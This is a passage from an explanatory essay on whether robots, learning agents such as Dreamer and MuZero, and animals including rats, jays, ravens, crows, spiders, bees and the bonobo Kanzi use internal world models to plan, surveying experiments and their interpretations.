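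Richens and colleagues also suggest that their result could replace some theories of how advanced thinking evolved, including theories that trace it to social life or to uncertain resources. If an animal faced simple choices between routes and a first mistake would kill it, it would need to know how its world works, whether or not it had companions. On their view, this knowledge could then support abilities such as imagination. The proof gives more support to the claim that the animal needs this knowledge than to the claim that the knowledge could lead to imagination. An animal could have the information in its dispositions to act, as Papineau suspects of the rat's knowledge that a lever brings food, and be unable to use it to imagine anything. To find out whether an animal or a trained network uses such information to plan, researchers have to test what happens when the world changes, or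 examine its internal workings.

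## Robots and simulated agents built with and without internal models

Engineers can inspect the systems they build, so they know whether a robot contains an explicit model. They can also remove a part and see what the robot can no longer do. As with designs on paper, neither a success nor a failure shows what every system needs.

### Robots that rely on the world

*Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition* (Hoffmann and Pfeifer, 2018) describes a two-legged machine that walks down a slope with no controller, sensors, motors or electronics. Its leg proportions, weight distribution and foot shape produce the steps. To walk on level ground, it needs some motors and sensors and a simple reflex-like controller.

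The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described even simpler controllers in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. One of his imaginary vehicles has a light sensor and a motor-driven wheel on each side. Each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, and more light on the sensor makes that wheel turn faster. When a lamp is on the left, the right wheel speeds up and the vehicle turns toward the lamp. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side instead, the vehicle turns away.

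Such a vehicle is strictly reactive. If a long glass screen stands between it and the lamp, it will drive up to the glass and stay there, since going around would mean turning away from the light. When the lamp goes out, both wheels stop, and nothing in the circuit stores which side the lamp was on.

The vehicle's body can partly substitute for memory, however. Suppose its wheels also turn slowly in the dark. If it had already turned toward the lamp, it will drive to where the lamp was, because its heading preserves the lamp's direction. A delayed response task therefore requires internal memory only if the experimenter rules this out, for example by spinning the vehicle round before releasing it. Nolfi (2002) argues in *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents* that agents with no internal state can solve relatively complex tasks, partly by exploiting such effects of their own movements.

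Rodney Brooks built robots at MIT from layers that each connected sensors to motors more or less directly. The first robot, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors. Its lowest layer steered it away from obstacles, the next sent it in a random direction about every ten seconds, and a third steered it toward distant places. The layers ran at the same time, and the higher ones could override the lower ones.

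Jonathan Connell, a student of Brooks, built a robot called Herbert to collect soda cans from desks. Herbert used a laser scanner to find cans and infrared sensors to avoid walls. Its hand closed whenever something broke a beam between the fingers, and the arm pulled back whenever the hand had closed, even if a person had put the can there. No part of the robot had to keep track of its progress, because the state of the hand showed it. But Herbert had no record of where it had seen cans, so it could not go back to one it had passed an hour earlier.

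Brooks concluded that it is better to "use the world as its own model". Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, summarises the idea as exchanging representation for control, since a creature that looks in the right place at the right time has less need to store what it would find there. He compares this to a jigsaw puzzle. If the shapes and colours of the pieces narrow the choices enough, a person can finish the puzzle by looking carefully, without planning moves. Kirsh accepts that a surprising amount of intelligent activity is like this, but doubts Brooks's suggestion that 97% of human activity is.

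Not all of Brooks's robots were reactive. Hoffmann and Pfeifer note that the modules in a layer could have internal states, though Brooks argued against calling them representations. In a later passage quoted in *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study with the same title as his best-known paper, Brooks says that he had rejected only the representation schemes of traditional AI, not all representation. Kirsh points out that the wires in these robots carry signals that vary with edges and other features of the surroundings, so the robots would have representations if that were enough. Kirsh thinks they lack symbols that they can combine in new ways, including ways that describe situations that do not exist.

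### Telling shapes apart by moving

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), the computer scientist Randall Beer analyses a simulated agent that moves left and right along a line while objects fall toward it. It has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Seven distance sensors, spread over 30 degrees, feed a network of seven sensory neurons, five interneurons and two motor neurons. Beer used an evolutionary algorithm instead of designing the circuits by hand. The algorithm chose the strengths of the connections and other settings by repeatedly varying them and keeping those that worked best.

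The agent first moves until the object is in the centre of its view, then scans back and forth across it. If the object is a circle, the scans get narrower until the agent is underneath. If it is a diamond, the agent moves well away. The two paths look much alike until the agent changes direction for the second time.

The agent's average score on 10,000 random trials was 97.08%. The score depends on how close the agent ended up to each circle and how far from each diamond, so it is not the proportion of objects classified correctly. The agent does badly with objects that start almost directly overhead. The body and the network are symmetrical, so when a diamond falls exactly on the centre line, nothing makes the agent go left or right, and it catches the diamond.

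This agent is not reactive either, because its five interneurons feed back into one another and each neuron's state depends on its earlier state. Beer holds that these states matter more for how they affect the agent's responses to later input than for any content an observer might assign to them. The task gives little reason to assign them content, since the object is present throughout the trial and the agent never has to act on an absent one.

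### Reaching around obstacles

A robot needs something more to avoid a dead end without first driving into it. *MURPHY* (Mel, 1988) describes a robot made of a camera pointed at an arm with three joints. One group of artificial neurons represents the joint angles, and another represents what the camera sees. In around an hour, the arm moved through about 4,000 of a billion possible positions while the network learned what each position looked like.

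After training, MURPHY could activate the neurons for an arm position without moving the arm. The network then produced a rough image of the arm in that position. To reach for a target, MURPHY tried small changes to the joint angles in this way, kept those that brought the hand in the image closer to the target, and then moved the real arm there in one step.

*Further Explorations in Visually-Guided Reaching* describes a later version of Mel's system, which added obstacles. The arm practised 17,000 of 3.3 billion possible positions in five hours. A search program outside the network proposed movements, and the network produced an image of each result. The program rejected a movement if the imagined arm overlapped an obstacle or if it had already tried that movement. When the program could go no further, it backed up and tried another route.

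MURPHY could therefore reach the target in layouts that Mel had designed to trap the arm, where the hand first has to move away from the target. The Braitenberg vehicle at the glass screen fails at this kind of problem. MURPHY usually needed fewer than 100 internal steps, which took about ten minutes on a computer of the time. Mel gives no overall success rate, but says that MURPHY failed consistently only when the gaps were too narrow for the grid of positions it searched.

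Imagined movements also served as practice. Mel used three imagined reaches to train a second mapping, from the direction the hand should move to the joint changes needed. MURPHY's next reaches to nearby targets were much more direct.

MURPHY plans by the standards of this literature, even with its motor output blocked. But it has no detached representation of the target, because the target is in front of the camera and triggers the search. The learned network also does not plan by itself. It predicts the results of movements, much as an emulator does, and a program that Mel wrote compares the predicted results.

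### Robots that model their own bodies

MURPHY learned how its arm looked in each position, but the arm never changed. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson reported a four-legged robot that could work out its own body plan and revise it after damage. It had eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint, and two sensors for the tilt of its body. Its initial information included the number of limb segments (eight) but not how they were connected.

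The robot started with a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program generated 15 candidate self-models, each a simulated body that would have tilted in roughly the same way. The program then searched for the movement whose predicted result varied most among the candidates, and the robot performed that movement. After 16 rounds, the robot used the best candidate to design a way of walking forward.

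Bongard and his colleagues compared this procedure with two others that used random movements. One collected all its data before building any models, and the other alternated between moving and modelling. They ran each procedure 30 times before damage and 30 times after part of a leg had broken off.

| Method | Runs that found the correct body plan | Average error of the self-model | Average error in the length of the broken leg |
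|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements, then modelling | 7 of 30 | 9.6 cm | 5.6 cm |
| Random movements alternating with modelling | 8 of 30 | 9.7 cm | 4.6 cm |
| Movements chosen by disagreement | 13 of 30 | 7.3 cm | 2.2 cm |

Even the best method got the body plan wrong more often than right. For the walking tests, the researchers took the self-model from the run whose candidates agreed most closely and used it to design 30 gaits. With these gaits, the real robot clearly tended to move forward, though not as far as the model predicted. It showed no such tendency with random movements. After the damage, the robot found a new gait that let it keep moving forward. The program had fewer possible injuries to consider because it kept the body plan fixed and looked only for changes in limb size.

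These comparisons show the value of choosing informative movements, but none of them includes a robot without a self-model. For that comparison, Bongard and his colleagues cite earlier robots that recovered from damage by physical trial and error, which took hundreds or thousands of tests.

Later self-models need less advance knowledge of the body. In 2022, Boyuan Chen, Lipson and colleagues had a robot arm move at random for about three hours in front of five cameras. A neural network learned to predict whether the body would occupy a given point in space at given joint angles. Its predictions were accurate to about 1% of the arm's workspace. The arm could use them to plan around obstacles, as MURPHY did, but in three dimensions. In 2025, Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson obtained a similar self-model from a single camera's video and used it to detect and adapt to damage.

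Some models of a robot's body can guide movement without supporting planning. In 2025, Sizhe Lester Li, Vincent Sitzmann and colleagues trained a network to predict how each visible point on a robot will shift when a motor moves slightly. These predictions are enough to steer even a soft robot with no joint sensors toward a position through a series of small corrections, but the robot can still end up stopped at an obstacle.

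### Practising inside a model

Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed Dreamer, a series of agents that learn mainly from imagined experience. It works like Sutton's Dyna but starts from camera images or other raw input:

1. A network compresses each input, together with what it has retained from earlier ones, into an internal state.
2. The network learns to predict the next internal state and the reward that will follow an action.
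3. Starting from states that really occurred, the agent imagines short sequences of actions, typically 15 steps long.
4. It learns a policy that does well in these sequences, and an estimate of the rewards that would come after they end.

The third and fourth steps count fully as offline use. When the agent acts in the real environment, it follows the policy without comparing alternatives.

In 2020, the first version of Dreamer averaged 823 out of 1,000 on 20 simulated control tasks after 5 million steps. A strong model-free agent needed 100 million steps to reach 786. The model thus mainly reduced the amount of experience needed for learning, which is valuable for robots. In 2022, Philipp Wu and colleagues used Dreamer to train a real four-legged robot, which learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour. When they began pushing it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand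 the pushes or get up again.

The third version of Dreamer, published in *Nature* in 2025, used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. One was to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which requires a long series of steps such as collecting wood, making tools and mining iron. Dreamer did this without examples of human play, and none of the model-free agents that Hafner and colleagues tested for comparison found a diamond. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey that had not been peer reviewed, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that agents using imagined sequences can match or exceed model-free ones in Atari games, continuous control and Minecraft.

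Dreamer 4, also from 2025, learned from recordings, including about 2,500 hours of people playing Minecraft, and practised in its world model without playing the game itself during training. It obtained a diamond in 0.7% of its attempts and an iron pickaxe, which a player needs in order to mine diamonds, in 29%. Agents that only imitated the recordings did worse, even when they could use the world model's internal states. In this comparison, practising in the model improved performance beyond what access to its representations provided.

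### Taking planning away

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017) used a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and planned by searching through possible continuations. When its developers removed the search and let the network choose moves directly, the program's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, a gap so large that the weaker player would almost never win. Yet the network alone was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten a professional player in 2015. It had learned by imitating the results of its own searches, so it kept some of the benefit of planning even without the search.

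AlphaGo Zero was given the rules of Go, whereas its successor MuZero had to learn a world model. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero did well even when it could simulate only six or seven moves before each action, too few to try every available action once.

Jessica Hamrick and colleagues at DeepMind varied MuZero's planning more systematically in a 2021 study of several games and control tasks. They found that planning helped most during training, when it gave the agent better choices to imitate and better experience to learn from. Short, simple searches worked as well as more complex ones except in the hardest reasoning tasks. Planning alone was not enough for the agent to generalise well to unfamiliar situations.

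Dreamer was also compared with PlaNet, an earlier agent from the same developers. PlaNet used a similar world model but searched for a good sequence of actions before every step. It averaged 332 on the 20 control tasks, while Dreamer averaged 823. Dreamer's lack of search was not the only difference between them, because Dreamer had also learned to estimate rewards beyond the end of an imagined sequence. Without these estimates, its performance depended much more on how far ahead it imagined.

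As with Dyna, a trained agent may therefore show little sign in operation of how much planning contributed to its behavior. It could also be a mistake to assume that a network trained without an explicit model or search does not plan, since some may have learned to do so on their own.

### Delay, hidden state, damage and new goals

A reactive system cannot respond correctly after a delay if neither its surroundings nor its body preserves the information it needs. It has the same difficulty when it cannot observe the relevant state. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory argues in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) that competent behaviour then requires an internal belief about the true state, which the agent updates as new observations arrive.

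A system can also make the update without a model that it can run forward. In 2015, Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone trained a model-free network to play the video game Pong with about half of the frames blanked out at random. The network saw one frame at a time but carried information between frames in memory, and it learned to play well. Tasks like this can distinguish systems with memory from reactive ones, but they can't show whether a system with memory also has a world model.

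Recovery from damage is a less decisive test for internal models than Bongard's robot might suggest. In 2015, Antoine Cully, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and colleagues built a six-legged robot that usually recovered from a broken or missing leg in under two minutes without diagnosing the damage. They had used a simulation of the undamaged robot to prepare a map of about 13,000 gaits and their predicted speeds. After an injury, the robot tried the most promising gait and measured its speed. If the result was poor, it lowered the predicted speeds of similar gaits and tried again. This process required predictions about gaits but no representation of the broken leg.

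A memory can be enough here too. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that an agent in an unknown environment can benefit from its history even when it sees the complete physical state, because past events help it identify how the environment works. In 2019, OpenAI used a model-free method and many randomly varied simulations to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. When the researchers disabled a joint in simulation, the hand slowed down and then gradually sped up again. The same thing happened when they erased the network's memory, which suggests that the memory had held information about the hand and the cube.

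Systems with and without internal models differ most clearly when they are given new goals. Ramanan Sekar, Hafner and colleagues showed this in 2020 with an agent that explored without any rewards. Like Bongard's robot, it looked for actions for which its models predicted different results. When the researchers then gave it a task, it learned a policy by practising in its world model, without further real experience. It did almost as well as a Dreamer agent that had received rewards for the task from the start. A model-free agent that has stored only the values of actions for one goal has no such model to practise in. A model-free agent trained on many goals may cope with new ones, but the proofs about general agents suggest that its choices must then carry much of the same information as a world model.

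A learned model doesn't guarantee this flexibility. MuZero's model predicts rewards and values, not the agent's surroundings. In 2023, Jinke He and colleagues found that the model becomes unreliable when it evaluates behavior that differs from its training, which limits how much planning can improve on what the agent already does.

Around 1990, Maja Matarić, working in Brooks's own laboratory, built Toto, an early robot that could pursue new goals. Toto was a layered robot with sonar sensors and a compass. As it followed walls, it assigned a small module to each landmark and linked the modules of neighbouring landmarks. When someone chose a destination, a signal spread through the links from that landmark's module, and Toto followed it back to its source. Unlike Herbert, Toto could return to any landmark it had visited.

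Lynn Andrea Stein then extended Toto so it could also go to places it had never visited. She gave it a floor plan and a program that worked out what its sensors would register at each point. While standing still, the robot "explored" the plan with the same layers it used for real exploration and added the landmarks to its map, so it could later drive to them.

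## Behavioural experiments on memory, foresight and planning in animals

We can read Toto's program to learn how it found its way, but psychologists who study animals have to work from behaviour, and a successful action alone is little evidence of how the animal did it. A rat that runs straight to its food may know where the food is, or it may only have stored the right turn for each junction. To find out, an experimenter changes something that the stored turns cannot reflect and records what the rat does before it can learn again. If the rat gets the new problem right at once, stored turns cannot explain its success, because they would have produced the old response. A slightly more elaborate mechanism might still explain it.

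### Learning a maze without a reward

In 1930, Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik put three groups of hungry rats through a maze with 14 junctions, once a day. One group found food at the end every time, and its errors fell steadily. Another group never found food and improved only a little. The third group found no food for the first ten days, then found some on the eleventh. On the twelfth day, its errors dropped to about the level of the group that had always found food. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had apparently learned the layout before they had any reason to show it.

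In the simplest kind of model-free learning, value spreads backward by one junction per run, so a single meal could not have taught the rats 14 turns. A system that credited every turn on the rewarded run would learn faster, but it would also credit the wrong turns. Even the rats that never found food improved slightly, perhaps because being lifted out of the maze at the end was rewarding. Behaviourists therefore suggested that the third group already had weak preferences for the right turns, and that the prospect of food made the rats act on them.

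A more recent alternative is the successor representation, which the computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan described in 1993. For each place, the animal stores how often it usually goes on from there to every other place. When it finds food, it can combine this record with the food's value to get a new value for every junction at once, without imagining any route step by step. But the record describes the animal's old routes, so the values it produces are wrong when a path closes or a new one opens. Detours and shortcuts are therefore a harder test than latent learning.

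Tolman also tested whether rats could take shortcuts. In 1946, he and two colleagues taught rats to cross a round table and follow a path that turned several corners before it reached food. They then blocked this path and opened 18 new ones radiating from the table. About 36% of the rats chose the path that led almost exactly to where the food had been, compared with about 6% expected by chance. In 1948, Tolman argued that rats have something like a map in their heads, and Gärdenfors cites his work as evidence that rats have an inner environment.

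Rats may have maps, but Tolman's shortcut experiment, his most famous evidence for them, does not show it. A lamp was shining near the food, so a rat could have succeeded by heading for the lamp, as a Braitenberg vehicle would. In 2013, Roddy Grieves and Paul Dudchenko found that rats failed to take a new shortcut, although they could take one they had used before.

### Making a reward worthless

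The choice between two levers described earlier was an outcome devaluation test. Seed, Clayton and colleagues explain in *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making* that this procedure tests one of two criteria for goal-directed behaviour. The action must change as soon as its outcome gains or loses value, even if the animal has not yet experienced the new consequences of acting. The other criterion is that the action must change when it stops causing the outcome.

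Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran the classic version in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and received another kind free. Then, away from the lever, the researchers gave some rats an injection that made them ill after eating the kind they had earned, and gave others the injection after they ate the free kind. When the researchers returned the lever, it delivered no food. Rats averse to the earned pellets pressed it less than rats averse to the free ones.

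Both groups had been ill, so illness itself cannot explain the difference between them. The lever delivered no food during the test, so the rats could not learn then that pressing it now brought something unpleasant. But the lever might still have reminded them of the pellets and so become less attractive to approach. In 1996, Dickinson and colleagues addressed this with a single pole that rats could push left for one food or right for another. After one food lost its value, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it, although they had to approach the same pole either way.

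Long training can remove this sensitivity. In a 1982 study, Adams found that rats pressed less for a devalued food if they had earned 100 pellets beforehand, but not if they had earned 500. The second group behaved like the animal with stored values. In 2003, Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau found both patterns in the same rats. Each rat had practised one action a little and another a lot, and devaluation affected only the less practised one. A single animal can therefore have both kinds of control, so it makes little sense to ask whether rats are model-based or model-free.

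However, practice does not always produce habits. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods can stay sensitive to devaluation after long training. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to create habits in people by overtraining them. Sensitivity to devaluation also does not show how a rat stores its knowledge, because the disposition Papineau describes would produce the same results as an explicit prediction.

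### The two-step task

In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published a task that can distinguish the two kinds of choice on every trial. Seventeen people each made about 200 pairs of choices for money. The first choice was between two symbols. One usually led to, say, a blue screen and the other to a green screen, but 30% of the time each led to the other symbol's usual screen. People then made a second choice on that screen, which was sometimes rewarded. The chances of reward drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

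Trials on which a symbol leads to its less usual screen reveal whether a person is using a world model. Suppose someone picks the symbol that usually leads to blue, but lands on green and wins. A person with a world model will switch to the other symbol, because it leads to green more often, whereas a person who only stores the value of actions will pick the same symbol again.

| Result of the last trial | Model-free choice | Model-based choice |
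|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Unusual screen, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Usual screen, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual screen, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

People's choices fell between the patterns in the two columns, and Daw and colleagues concluded that people combine both methods. Hundreds of later studies used the balance between the methods to measure how much a person plans.

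One objection to this measure came in 2015, when Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed that a model-free system can produce the model-based pattern if it treats the place of the last reward as a cue. It could learn the rule "after a win on green, pick the symbol that leads to green" by trial and error, and follow it without predicting anything. This is a bigger problem with laboratory animals, which practise the task for thousands of trials, than with people who have just read the instructions.

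In 2020, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare objected that people may plan more than their choices in the task suggest. They argued that many participants in ordinary versions plan with a mistaken model of the task, which can look like a mixture of planning and habit. When the two researchers explained the task with a story that gave a reason for every event, participants made almost purely model-based choices.

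### Storing food for tomorrow

Rats pressing a lever and people playing for money need only consider what they want now. Gärdenfors thought animals could plan only for such present needs. In 1995 he accepted that apes plan, but held that they do so because they are hungry, thirsty, tired or frightened at the time. One of his sources was a remark that Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzee Sultan made tools only when he could see the reward. Planning for future needs requires a detached representation of them, and Gärdenfors saw no evidence that any species except humans had one. Psychologists call a similar claim the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

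Caroline Raby and colleagues tested the claim in 2007 with western scrub-jays, which hide food and recover it later. Over six mornings, eight jays alternated between waking up in a room that always had breakfast and one that never did. The birds then unexpectedly received whole pine nuts in the evening, with trays in both rooms to hide them in. They hid about three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast as in the other. In a second experiment, one room offered peanuts for breakfast and the other dog food, and the birds tended to hide each food in the room that didn't serve it.

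The birds had no chance to hide nuts during training, so a reward for hiding them in the right room cannot explain the result. Jays might still have an inherited tendency to store food where they have been hungry, or to spread each kind of food evenly, without thinking about the next morning. The finding may also be specific to the species. According to the review *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025), it did not replicate in Canada jays, which belong to the same family.

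Raby's experiment also does not fully separate present from future needs, since a jay may want nuts on the evening it hides them. Later experiments used the fact that a bird which has just eaten its fill of one food temporarily prefers another. Lucy Cheke and Nicola Clayton fed Eurasian jays their fill of one food before they hid supplies and of a different food before they recovered them. The jays came to hide what they would want later, even when they did not want it at the time. This is the most direct evidence against Gärdenfors's claim. But the birds had several rounds of hiding and recovery, so they could have learned which food was more rewarding to recover, and jays are specialised by evolution for hiding food.

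In 2006, Mariam Naqshbandi and William Roberts tested foresight in two squirrel monkeys without relying on food storage. They let the monkeys choose between one date and four. The dates made them thirsty, and the researchers took away their water and returned it much sooner if a monkey had chosen one date. The monkeys gradually shifted to the smaller portion, though they were not thirsty when they chose. This gradual shift suggests that delayed consequences can train a choice, but it does not show that the monkeys foresaw their thirst. In a later study, rhesus monkeys did not make the same shift.

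### Ravens and the value of a bottle cap

In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Kabadayi and Osvath gave five hand-raised ravens two tasks that wild ravens do not perform, to rule out specialised instincts. In one, the bird dropped a stone of a certain size into a box to release food. In the other, it gave a person a bottle cap in exchange for food. The birds first practised each task and learned that certain other objects were useless. Later, in another place with neither the box nor the trading partner in sight, they chose from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones. The box or the partner appeared only after a delay.

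In some tests, the tray also held a small treat that the raven could eat at once. Four ravens did each task at first, but one discovered how to open the box without a stone and took no part in the later stone tests. The numbers below show how often the birds chose the useful object, in the order of the tests.

| Test | Stone | Bottle cap |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
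| 15-minute delay, with a treat on the tray | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| 17-hour delay | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| Immediate use, with a treat on the tray | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

Kabadayi and Osvath stress that the ravens chose correctly on the first trial of each task, before they had experienced the delay. They also stress that the ravens gave up the treat more often when they could use the object sooner, which suggests that the ravens were thinking about when the reward would come. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that if the object were simply attractive, the delay should make no difference.

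Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that a system with no world model can produce much of this pattern. His simulated raven stores two kinds of value. The value v belongs to a behaviour in the presence of a stimulus, such as taking the bottle cap. The value w belongs to a stimulus itself, such as the sight of the trading partner. Whenever a behaviour leads from stimulus S to a new stimulus S′, both values move a fraction α of the way toward what S′ is worth:

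- change in v = α [u(S′) + w(S′) − v]
- change in w(S) = α [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here u is an inborn value, which food has and a bottle cap does not. Lind set α at 0.2 and the food's value at 6. If w starts at zero, the trading partner's w is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 after one rewarded exchange. On the next exchange, the cap leads to a partner worth 1.2, so the cap's own w rises to 0.24. After dozens of exchanges, it approaches 6. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement, and dog trainers use it to teach dogs to work for the sound of a clicker.

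The ravens had practised the exchange 35 times before their first test, so a simulated raven with the same training reaches for the cap on its first trial. It also resists the treat. Lind gave the treat a value of 2, so if taking the cap has a stored value of 6, his choice rule makes the bird e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to take the cap. The simulation also reproduces the effect of delay, because in the last test every correct choice led straight to food. When Lind removed w and kept only v, the simulated raven failed, because taking the cap does not itself produce food and so could not gain value.

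Lind's simulations do not match all the experimental results. They underestimated how often the ravens chose the stone, which he attributes to the birds' long experience with people and objects. They also predicted that a raven would almost never take the treat instead of the cap, but the birds did so in about a quarter of trials. The worst match was with Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call's earlier study of apes. In one condition, two new apes received food for carrying a tool back to the test room, without having to use it. They did this only 2 times in 16, fewer than in Lind's simulation. If the apes had wanted the tool only for its stored value, they should have carried it back more often. Lind replies that the connection between tool and food was unclear in this condition, and that two of the apes in the study never attempted the problem.

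*Great apes can defer exchange* (2013) had already noted the same difficulty in its own results, since the apes may have picked the right item only because rewards had followed it so often. Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) responded to similar, earlier objections to the raven study in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*. They defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what the animal currently senses, in areas for which it has no predisposition. Lind points out that his model meets this definition, although it cannot simulate outcomes or rearrange information internally. Meeting the definition therefore does not show that an animal has a world model.

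The dispute continued over a theory by the philosopher Christoph Hoerl and the psychologist Teresa McCormack that animals keep an up-to-date picture of the present but do not represent other times. In *A theory stuck in evolutionary and historical time*, Osvath and Kabadayi (2019) objected that Hoerl and McCormack had misdescribed the raven results, and doubted that there are two separate systems for dealing with time. But correcting that description would not answer Lind, who reconstructed the experiments in detail. To answer him, researchers needed a test in which the most valuable object is the wrong choice.

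### When every tool is valuable

Experiments with children helped show that such a test was necessary. Kabadayi and Osvath had noted that their ravens did better than four-year-olds in a similar experiment. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) describes a later study that offered children two objects. Both had led to a reward before, but only one would solve the problem the children had just seen. Children under five chose at random, although they could remember the problem. Children, and perhaps ravens, can therefore pass the older kind of test by choosing the most attractive object.

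Boeckle and colleagues trained New Caledonian crows to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a dispenser. The crows also learned a sequence of events that involved only the tube. They saw the tube with food inside, chose from a box of objects in another compartment five minutes later, and got access to the tube ten minutes after that. In the test, they saw either the platform or the dispenser instead. The stick had the strongest recent link with food but was never the correct tool, and the tool that was correct on one trial was wrong on the next.

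Nine crows began the training and four completed it. In the test, those four scored 9, 7, 7 and 3 out of 10. Guessing among the five objects would give 2 on average. The first three scores are above chance even if the crows considered only the three tools. A stored value for each tool cannot produce this result, because the crows' choices depended on which apparatus they had seen.

A crow might still have succeeded without thinking about the future. It had learned that stones go with the platform, so it could remember the platform for five minutes and then reach for a stone. This would be a more complicated version of the delayed response task, and Gärdenfors would call the representation cued. Boeckle and colleagues accept that they cannot completely rule out associative learning, and they suggest a good control, which is to remove or destroy the apparatus while the crow watches. A crow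 that only matches tools to what it has seen would still take the stone, while one that chooses a tool for future use should take the piece of apple.

Choosing one tool is also a very short plan. *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (2019) reports problems in which crows had to use a stick to get a stone and then the stone to get food, or the reverse. Each stage was out of sight of the others, and another apparatus held a tool that would not help. The crows kept track of the hidden tools and performed the steps in order. This comes closer to Gulz's definition of planning, because getting the stone is useful only as a step toward something else. A crow could still have learned during training to value each tool wherever it found one, but that would not explain how it chose which of two hidden tools to fetch.

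### Spiders and honeybees

Some of the best evidence for representations of absent things comes from *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders with tiny brains. They hunt other spiders, often by long detours. In 1997, Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson placed *Portia* on top of a post from which it could see prey at the end of one of two raised walkways. To reach the prey, the spider had to climb down, lose sight of it and walk to the start of the correct walkway, sometimes past the start of the wrong one. The spiders chose the correct route more often than expected by chance, without practising it first.

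Before the spider sets off, it turns its eyes along the walkways. Work by Tarsitano and Richard Andrew suggests that it visually follows a walkway back from the prey, abandons it on reaching a gap, and then heads for the part where it has found an unbroken path. Because the spider searches with its eyes while the route is in view, it has to remember only where to go first and does not need a map of the whole route. This resembles what Kirsh's jigsaw player does, except that the spider has to act after the route is out of view.

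*Portia* also seems to remember what it is hunting. In 2014, Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson showed spiders one kind of prey, sent them on a detour, and sometimes switched the prey for another kind before they arrived. The spiders were less likely to attack after a switch, though they readily attacked either kind when there was no switch. This suggests a lasting representation of the prey, but a cued one, because seeing the prey at the start triggered it.

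There is a longer dispute about whether honeybees use a mental map. In 1986, James Gould caught bees as they left the hive for a familiar feeding place and released them somewhere else. They flew directly toward the feeding place, along a route they had apparently never taken. In 1991, Fred Dyer repeated the experiment from a site where the bees could see fewer familiar landmarks, and they mostly flew in the direction that would have taken them from the hive to the feeding place. Gould's bees may therefore have compared the view with a remembered one, which would not require a map.

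In 2005, Randolf Menzel and colleagues moved bees to unfamiliar release points and used radar to follow their whole flights. The bees first flew the course they would have flown if nobody had moved them, then searched, and finally headed straight for the hive or, in some cases, the feeder. Seed and colleagues, who did not all agree on such questions, describe flights like these as new behaviour that no conditioned response can explain. Critics such as Holk Cruse and Rüdiger Wehner showed in 2011 that a network with separate memories of directions, distances and landmarks can produce many of the same flights without combining them into a map.

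In 2023, Menzel and colleagues reported a stronger test. They caught bees that had followed another bee's dance but never visited the food, and released them away from the hive. The bees first flew the direction and distance the dance had indicated, which took them to the wrong place. They then searched more in the direction of the true location than expected if they knew only a direction and distance. If that is right, the dance had given them a place they could approach from a new starting point. Even so, the dance had cued the representation. Seed and colleagues add that a bee can calculate a route without any idea that flying it will cause the bee to arrive.

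### Imaginary juice

Researchers tested whether Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with people by pointing to symbols, could represent something absent. *A bonobo tracks imaginary juice* describes how a researcher tipped an empty pitcher over two empty cups, as if pouring, and then pretended to pour one cup back. When asked where the juice was, Kanzi, then 43, pointed to the other cup. Bastos and Krupenye (2026) report three experiments of this kind, one with pretend grapes, in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*.

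Kanzi was right in roughly 68% to 69% of the critical trials, where guessing would give 50%, according to a news summary, Particle.news' *Bonobo Kanzi Shown to Track Pretend Objects in Rigorous Science Study*. He received no reward in those trials, so he did not learn the answers from the test itself. When he could choose between real juice and a cup into which someone had pretended to pour it, he took the real juice 77.8% of the time, which suggests he did not believe that the pretend cups held juice he could not see.

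Bastos and Krupenye say that Kanzi had a secondary representation, one decoupled from reality in Leslie's sense. "There is juice in this cup" has to guide his pointing without leading him to try to drink it. A simpler possibility is that he had learned from real drinks to avoid a cup that someone has just emptied, and applied the same rule to empty cups. His preference for real juice does not rule this out, because he could see the juice. Bastos and Krupenye conclude that they ruled out the key alternatives, but this one is hard to rule out in an experiment where the emptied cup is the wrong choice.

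Kanzi followed a pretence that people had started. The psychologist Paul Harris told Live Science (*Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, 2026) that it would be "a big leap" to compare this with two-year-olds, who routinely invent pretend scenes themselves. The experimenter's gestures cued each of Kanzi's representations, whereas a child who picks up an empty cup and pretends to drink from it comes up with the idea. Kanzi died in March 2025 (Mongabay, *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations*, 2026), so nobody can test him further, and apes without his training might not behave the same way.

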